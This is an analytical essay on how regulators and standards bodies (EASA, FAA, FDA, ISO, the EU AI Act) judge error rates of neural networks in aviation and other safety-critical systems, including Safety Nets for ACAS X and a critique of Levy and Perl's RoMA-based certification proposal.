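A train or a taxiing aircraft can usually brake and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying. When a runway detector withholds an answer, the crew can abandon the approach if the aircraft is still high enough. If fog caused the problem, a second approach will probably end the same way, so the crew needs other landing equipment or another airport within range of the remaining fuel. If a later version of the system is meant to land the aircraft after the only pilot has fallen ill, it cannot rely on a pilot to take over.

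Withholding an answer is even riskier in some systems. If two aircraft are 20 seconds from a collision, giving the crew no advice may be as bad as giving the wrong advice.

### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, takes its advice from tables that list the best manoeuvre for each situation. These tables are too large for the computers on today's aircraft. The full tables need hundreds of gigabytes and even a heavily reduced one needs at least 4 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A small neural network can approximate such a table, but it makes some errors, and a single error could turn an aircraft towards another.

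Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine a network with a table of corrections to its mistakes. They train the network on every entry in the original table, run it on every entry again and store the correct advice wherever it is wrong. In flight, the program gives the stored advice if the situation is in this smaller table, and otherwise uses the network. The stored advice is always correct, and the system never has to refuse to answer.

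The training data already include every situation on the grid of permitted values, so no separate test set is necessary and overfitting is welcome. Christensen and colleagues built two such systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The grid totals and correction counts in the table below follow from their figures. A MiB is about a million bytes.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
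|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations on the grid | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems match the original table at every grid point and calculate their advice in under a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on generalisation bounds, because the error on the grid is exactly zero.

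Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the program rounds each situation to the nearest one, whereas the original systems interpolate between points. The horizontal grid has steps of 9 degrees in direction and up to 8,000 feet in distance, and no proof shows that the rounded advice is right between grid points. An earlier 2021 study of Safety Nets proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Agreement with the table guarantees safe advice only if the table is correct.

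The two systems are simplified prototypes. The horizontal one assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with 53,792 in the prototype.

The 4 GiB figure belongs to a much larger table, so it is fairer to compare the Safety Nets with a plain list of the prototype's own answers. Such a list would need only one byte per grid point, because the program returns only a manoeuvre and the position in the list would identify the situation. The horizontal list would take about 2.1 MiB and the vertical one about 34.8 MiB. Both are smaller than the Safety Nets and would give identical advice without a neural network. Christensen and colleagues expect that more compact storage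 could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but half a byte is enough for its nine possible manoeuvres, which would reduce the plain list to 17.4 MiB. The prototypes show that the construction works, but not yet that it saves memory. It might save memory at full scale, where a plain list for one of the horizontal networks would need more than a gigabyte.

The method requires a complete specification, which here is a table with the right answer for every situation on the grid. The network in this task only compresses a function that people had already computed. Most learned tasks, including runway detection, have no such table.

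## What regulators and standards require

A developer seeking approval for a runway detector cannot list the correct output for every possible image, so the authority has to judge the detector largely from samples. EASA asks for an error bound but does not say how low it must be. The main American and international frameworks set no general error rate for learned models either. Regulators do set numerical requirements for whole aircraft functions, and the applicant has to work out what they imply for the model.

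### EASA's objectives

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). It is guidance, not law, and lists numbered objectives with examples of the evidence EASA expects to accept. The applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds" under objective LM-04 and checks them on the test set under LM-14.

EASA gives no value for the permitted gap ε or for δ, and leaves applicants to define and document acceptable levels for their metrics. Two applicants could therefore both claim a true error of at most 0.1% on very different amounts of evidence. If the model makes no test errors, supporting that claim takes about 3,000 independent images when δ is 0.05 and about 6,900 when δ is 0.001.

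The applicant's choice must fit the rest of the safety case. Under LM-09, applicants feed the detector's test results back into the safety assessment of the whole system. For large airliners, European and American guidance on that assessment limits catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, hazardous ones to 10⁻⁷ and major ones to 10⁻⁵. A detector could therefore meet LM-04 with a valid but weak bound and still fail the safety assessment.

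Because advance bounds for large networks are usually too loose, EASA accepts bounds from the testing phase for now. It mentions the drawback that the applicant needs a large test set as well as the training data. LM-14 also adds little in this case, since checking a test-set bound against the same test set is circular. LM-14 is a weak check on advance bounds too, because it can expose a bound that is too low but not one that is too high to be useful. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% would pass easily, because the test error was 3.4%, and a vacuous bound would always pass.

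EASA's requirements for the test data are stricter. The test set must share no data point with the training or validation sets. Ideally it consists of real data, supplemented where appropriate with synthetic data, for example for conditions at the edge of the flight envelope, so the synthetic LARD images would not be enough on their own. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate existing model, as in the Safety Nets. It also warns that changing the data or the training after a failed test may invalidate the test set.

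Other objectives deal with problems that an average error rate can hide. Applicants have to analyse how much the result of training depends on factors such as the random starting point, which could reveal the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. They also test the finished model on noisy, unfamiliar and deliberately misleading inputs, and on difficult weather within the operational design domain. EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in service. It initially limits its guidance on unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, to functions at low assurance levels, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to provide.

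### The MLEAP project

EASA expected a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to fill in several of these objectives. The French measurement laboratory LNE, the software company Numalis and Airbus Protect carried out the project over two years. According to EASA's slides, its work on generalisation was meant to find quantifiable guarantees for five objectives, including LM-04 and LM-14.

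The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), reviews the available bounds and warns developers against misreading them. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, as Jiang and colleagues also found. The report also lists common mistakes, such as splitting the data poorly or choosing a model of the wrong complexity. Avoiding these mistakes should improve a detector but does not bound its error.

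MLEAP's findings on data are more of a concern for anyone relying on a test-set bound. Its researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, then tested tools for assessing this. No tool could isolate even some of those factors. The researchers found that the results were fuzzy and needed careful expert analysis, but helped to organise an assessment. A developer who finds 100 errors in 10,000 images can calculate the upper limit on the error rate to several digits, but whether those images represent future landings is still largely a matter of expert judgement.

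The project's three test cases also show how far performance targets can be from safety targets. Software that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions had a target word error rate of 10%. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 35% of ten-word instructions would be fully correct. Software that looks for damage on aircraft had a target accuracy of 95%. Such figures may be acceptable if a person checks every result, but then the system's safety depends on how well that person checks. The third case, a neural network for collision avoidance between drones, had to match its lookup tables completely.

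### The European drafts of 2025 and 2026

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, which can operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present (EASA, 2026). The draft splits the objective on generalisation bounds into a priori and a posteriori parts, which could make the interim place of test-set bounds in Issue 02 permanent. Comments closed on 12 August, and in September EASA still referred to the document as a proposed issue.

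EASA is developing the binding rules separately. In November 2025, it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to EASA, the new rules should maintain the current level of safety. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March and that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules.

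Under the first proposal, organisations would define their own measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA says it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in the same article that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft if nobody can follow how they reach decisions. Taken strictly, this would rule out a neural runway detector however well it did in tests. EASA is less strict. It wants pilots to get the information they need at the time and engineers to get a more technical account of the system.

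In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) rejects trading safety for performance, writing that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". How much evidence it asks for, however, depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

Proposed Issue 03 complicates this by introducing a net safety benefit. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, traditional certification considers what happens when a system fails but gives no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the draft, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if an EASA board agreed. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures.

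The idea has some merit. Suppose that crews overlook one occupied runway in 100, and that a warning system catches half of those they overlook. Even this imperfect system would reduce the rate to one in 200, so requiring very costly evidence could keep a useful warning out of cockpits. But if crews come to trust the system and overlook one runway in 50 themselves, the rate returns to one in 100 and the benefit disappears. The benefit therefore depends on how crews behave once the system is installed, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

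### Other sectors

The table compares EASA's guidance with five other frameworks. In every row, the developer proposes or chooses the error rate, though the authority may have to agree to it.

| Framework | Main evidence | How it treats safety and performance |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Error bounds, independent tests and a system safety assessment | Failure limits for the whole function |
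| US aviation (FAA) | The same kind of system assessment, with methods agreed for each project | Failure limits for the whole function |
| SAE and EUROCAE process standard | Records of each development step and its verification | More rigorous work for more critical functions |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | A safety argument supported by data and tests | No unreasonable risk |
| US medical devices (FDA) | Clinical or other independent test data | Benefits weighed against risks |
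| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Tests against thresholds set beforehand | Remaining risk must be acceptable |

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration plans to introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and to work within existing aviation rules as far as possible. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which change in operation and so need a different kind of assurance. The roadmap has no equivalent of LM-04's explicit request for a generalisation bound, but an American applicant could still use such a bound to support the safety assessment.

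Both authorities have taken part in developing a shared standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce it, under the name ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is a process standard, so it covers the steps for specifying, training and verifying a model and the records engineers should keep. Following those steps makes mistakes less likely but does not by itself establish how often the model errs.

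For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a document ISO can issue before it has agreed a full standard. Manufacturers use it to derive safety requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety goals, and to build an argument that the component meets them. They choose the measures and target values themselves. The document supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera does not recognise an unusual obstacle.

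Regulators can approve a medical device using numerical targets that appear in no general rule. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Before the trial, the developers had set goals that the system should find at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. In the published trial (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it found 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. The first figure met its goal, but its 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which does not establish that the true rate is above 85%.

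A miss rate of 13% would be intolerable in many aviation functions, but a medical device with that rate can be worth approving if many patients would otherwise go unexamined, because US law has the FDA weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risks. This is closer to a weighted sum than to a fixed limit. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) recommends test data independent of the training data, results for relevant groups of patients and a statement of uncertainty, but it doesn't set a common pass mark. Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market by a simpler route, in which the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

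### The AI Act's accuracy duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but the Act sets no minimum. The company that puts a system on the market must provide instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. European standards bodies are writing more detailed standards, and the European Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

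Article 9 is stricter than the phrase "appropriate level" suggests. Providers must test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they define in advance, and the remaining risk must be judged acceptable. A provider would break this rule by choosing its threshold after seeing the results, but might still comply if it chose a lenient one beforehand, unless somebody successfully argued that the threshold was inappropriate for the system's purpose.

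According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, which is why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07.

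### Is an acceptable failure rate missing?

Levy and Perl complain that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in quantitative terms or provides a method for verifying it. They are right that general laws such as the AI Act set no number, and that this leaves a great deal to providers, many of whom assess their own systems. But Article 9 of the Act does require a threshold, so the gap in the law is narrower than they suggest. The Act lacks a value for that threshold and an independent body to choose it.

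Their complaint fits aviation less well. Aviation authorities have set acceptable failure rates for whole functions, and Pai's braking example derives a limit for each image from such a rate. Aviation lacks an agreed method for doing this, including which value of δ to use and how to count correlated images.

Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, citing the 10⁻⁹ limit and DO-178, the standard for aircraft software. But aviation guidelines for software rely on rigorous development rather than failure probabilities. Aviation is therefore a precedent for an authority setting a numerical limit, but not for using a statistical test to show that software meets it.

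### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl propose that an authority publicly set the acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances a system has to withstand. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society tolerates in exchange for mobility. The developer would then run a statistical test that an independent body could repeat without access to the model's internal workings. The system would pass if the test's upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than the permitted rate. An updated model would have to take the test again.

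The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies, keeping each change within a set size. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution and, if not, tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the normal curve to calculate how often a disturbance would raise the confidence in a wrong class above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images of one class, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

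RoMA assumes a normal distribution, which lets it estimate failure rates far too low to observe. Suppose that, over 1,000 disturbed copies of an input, the highest confidence in a wrong label averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a failure means reaching 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. Without the assumption, 1,000 copies with no failures would support only an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate.

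A sample of 1,000 can show whether the middle of the distribution looks normal, but it contains almost no information about the tail six standard deviations out. If a disturbance that occurs once in 10,000 cases, perhaps glare from a particular angle, always makes the network fail, the sample will miss it about 90% of the time. The true failure rate would be at least 10⁻⁴, some 100,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

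RoMA's reported estimates agree well with exact results where researchers could compare the two. On small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the values often failed the normality check, yet the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. These results are encouraging for failure rates of a few per cent. But they are no evidence that the method works at aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that limit.

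If the values do not follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest changing the set of disturbances until they do, or checking every possible disturbance, which is feasible only for small problems. Changing the set is risky because the certificate would then cover the disturbances the test can handle, which may not be the ones the system will meet. Levy and Perl would flag the remaining disturbances as uncertified, but a car would still encounter them.

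Hoeffding's inequality also requires a very large sample when the margin must be small. In an example by Levy and Perl, a network detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, and the permitted failure rate is 10⁻⁹. They point out that the developer can calculate the required sample size in advance. At 99% confidence, it is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images per second. A better inequality could reduce this to about 4.6 billion, but the images must still be independent. Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it. The example also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour of operation, although a camera takes thousands of images in an hour.

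The restriction to small disturbances matters even more. The tools start from images that the network already gets right, so they measure whether a correct answer is stable. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in ordinary images but never changes its answer when the image changes slightly. Its measured failure rate would be close to zero. Levy and Perl call the result an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, but it leaves out every image that the network already gets wrong, as well as thick fog, unfamiliar objects and deliberate attacks.

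The two parts of the proposal do not depend on each other. An authority could set the allowed failure rate and have an independent laboratory verify it on fresh images with the exact binomial limit. This test would measure correctness as well as stability, without assuming a normal distribution. It could not demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, but it could show that a system meets the much higher limits per encounter that engineers derive when other protections exist.

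### The case for judging each system separately

The consequences of an error rate depend on the system. Pai's detector of "No Entry" signs can be allowed to miss one image in ten because it examines 12 images and the crew are also watching. A detector that steered an aircraft by itself would need a lower miss rate. A single limit for all such detectors would therefore be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

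A score also means little until someone defines what counts as an error, such as how closely a detector's box must match the true one. An authority that set only the score would encourage developers to choose an easier criterion, the most favourable operating conditions or as many nearly identical images as possible. To prevent this, it would have to set these terms too, which would mean examining the particular system.

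For new uses, the authority may not know what to compare the system with. Levy and Perl observe that in emergency response and some medical decisions there is no agreed failure rate and no historical record to derive one from. An authority that sets a limit too early could reject systems that are better than current practice or approve worse ones.

Judging each case separately has its own drawbacks. The developer usually knows more about the system than the authority does, and the public may never learn what error rate they agreed on. Applicants may also get different limits for the same function. Levy and Perl's demand for a public threshold addresses these problems better than their test addresses verification.

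For a narrow function such as finding a runway from a specified distance, an authority could reasonably publish a limit, δ, the criterion for an error and the unit of counting, and revise them as evidence accumulates. A law that covers everything from hiring software to medical devices cannot set one number for every use, but it could require providers to register their thresholds with an outside body before testing, so that lenient thresholds would at least be visible.
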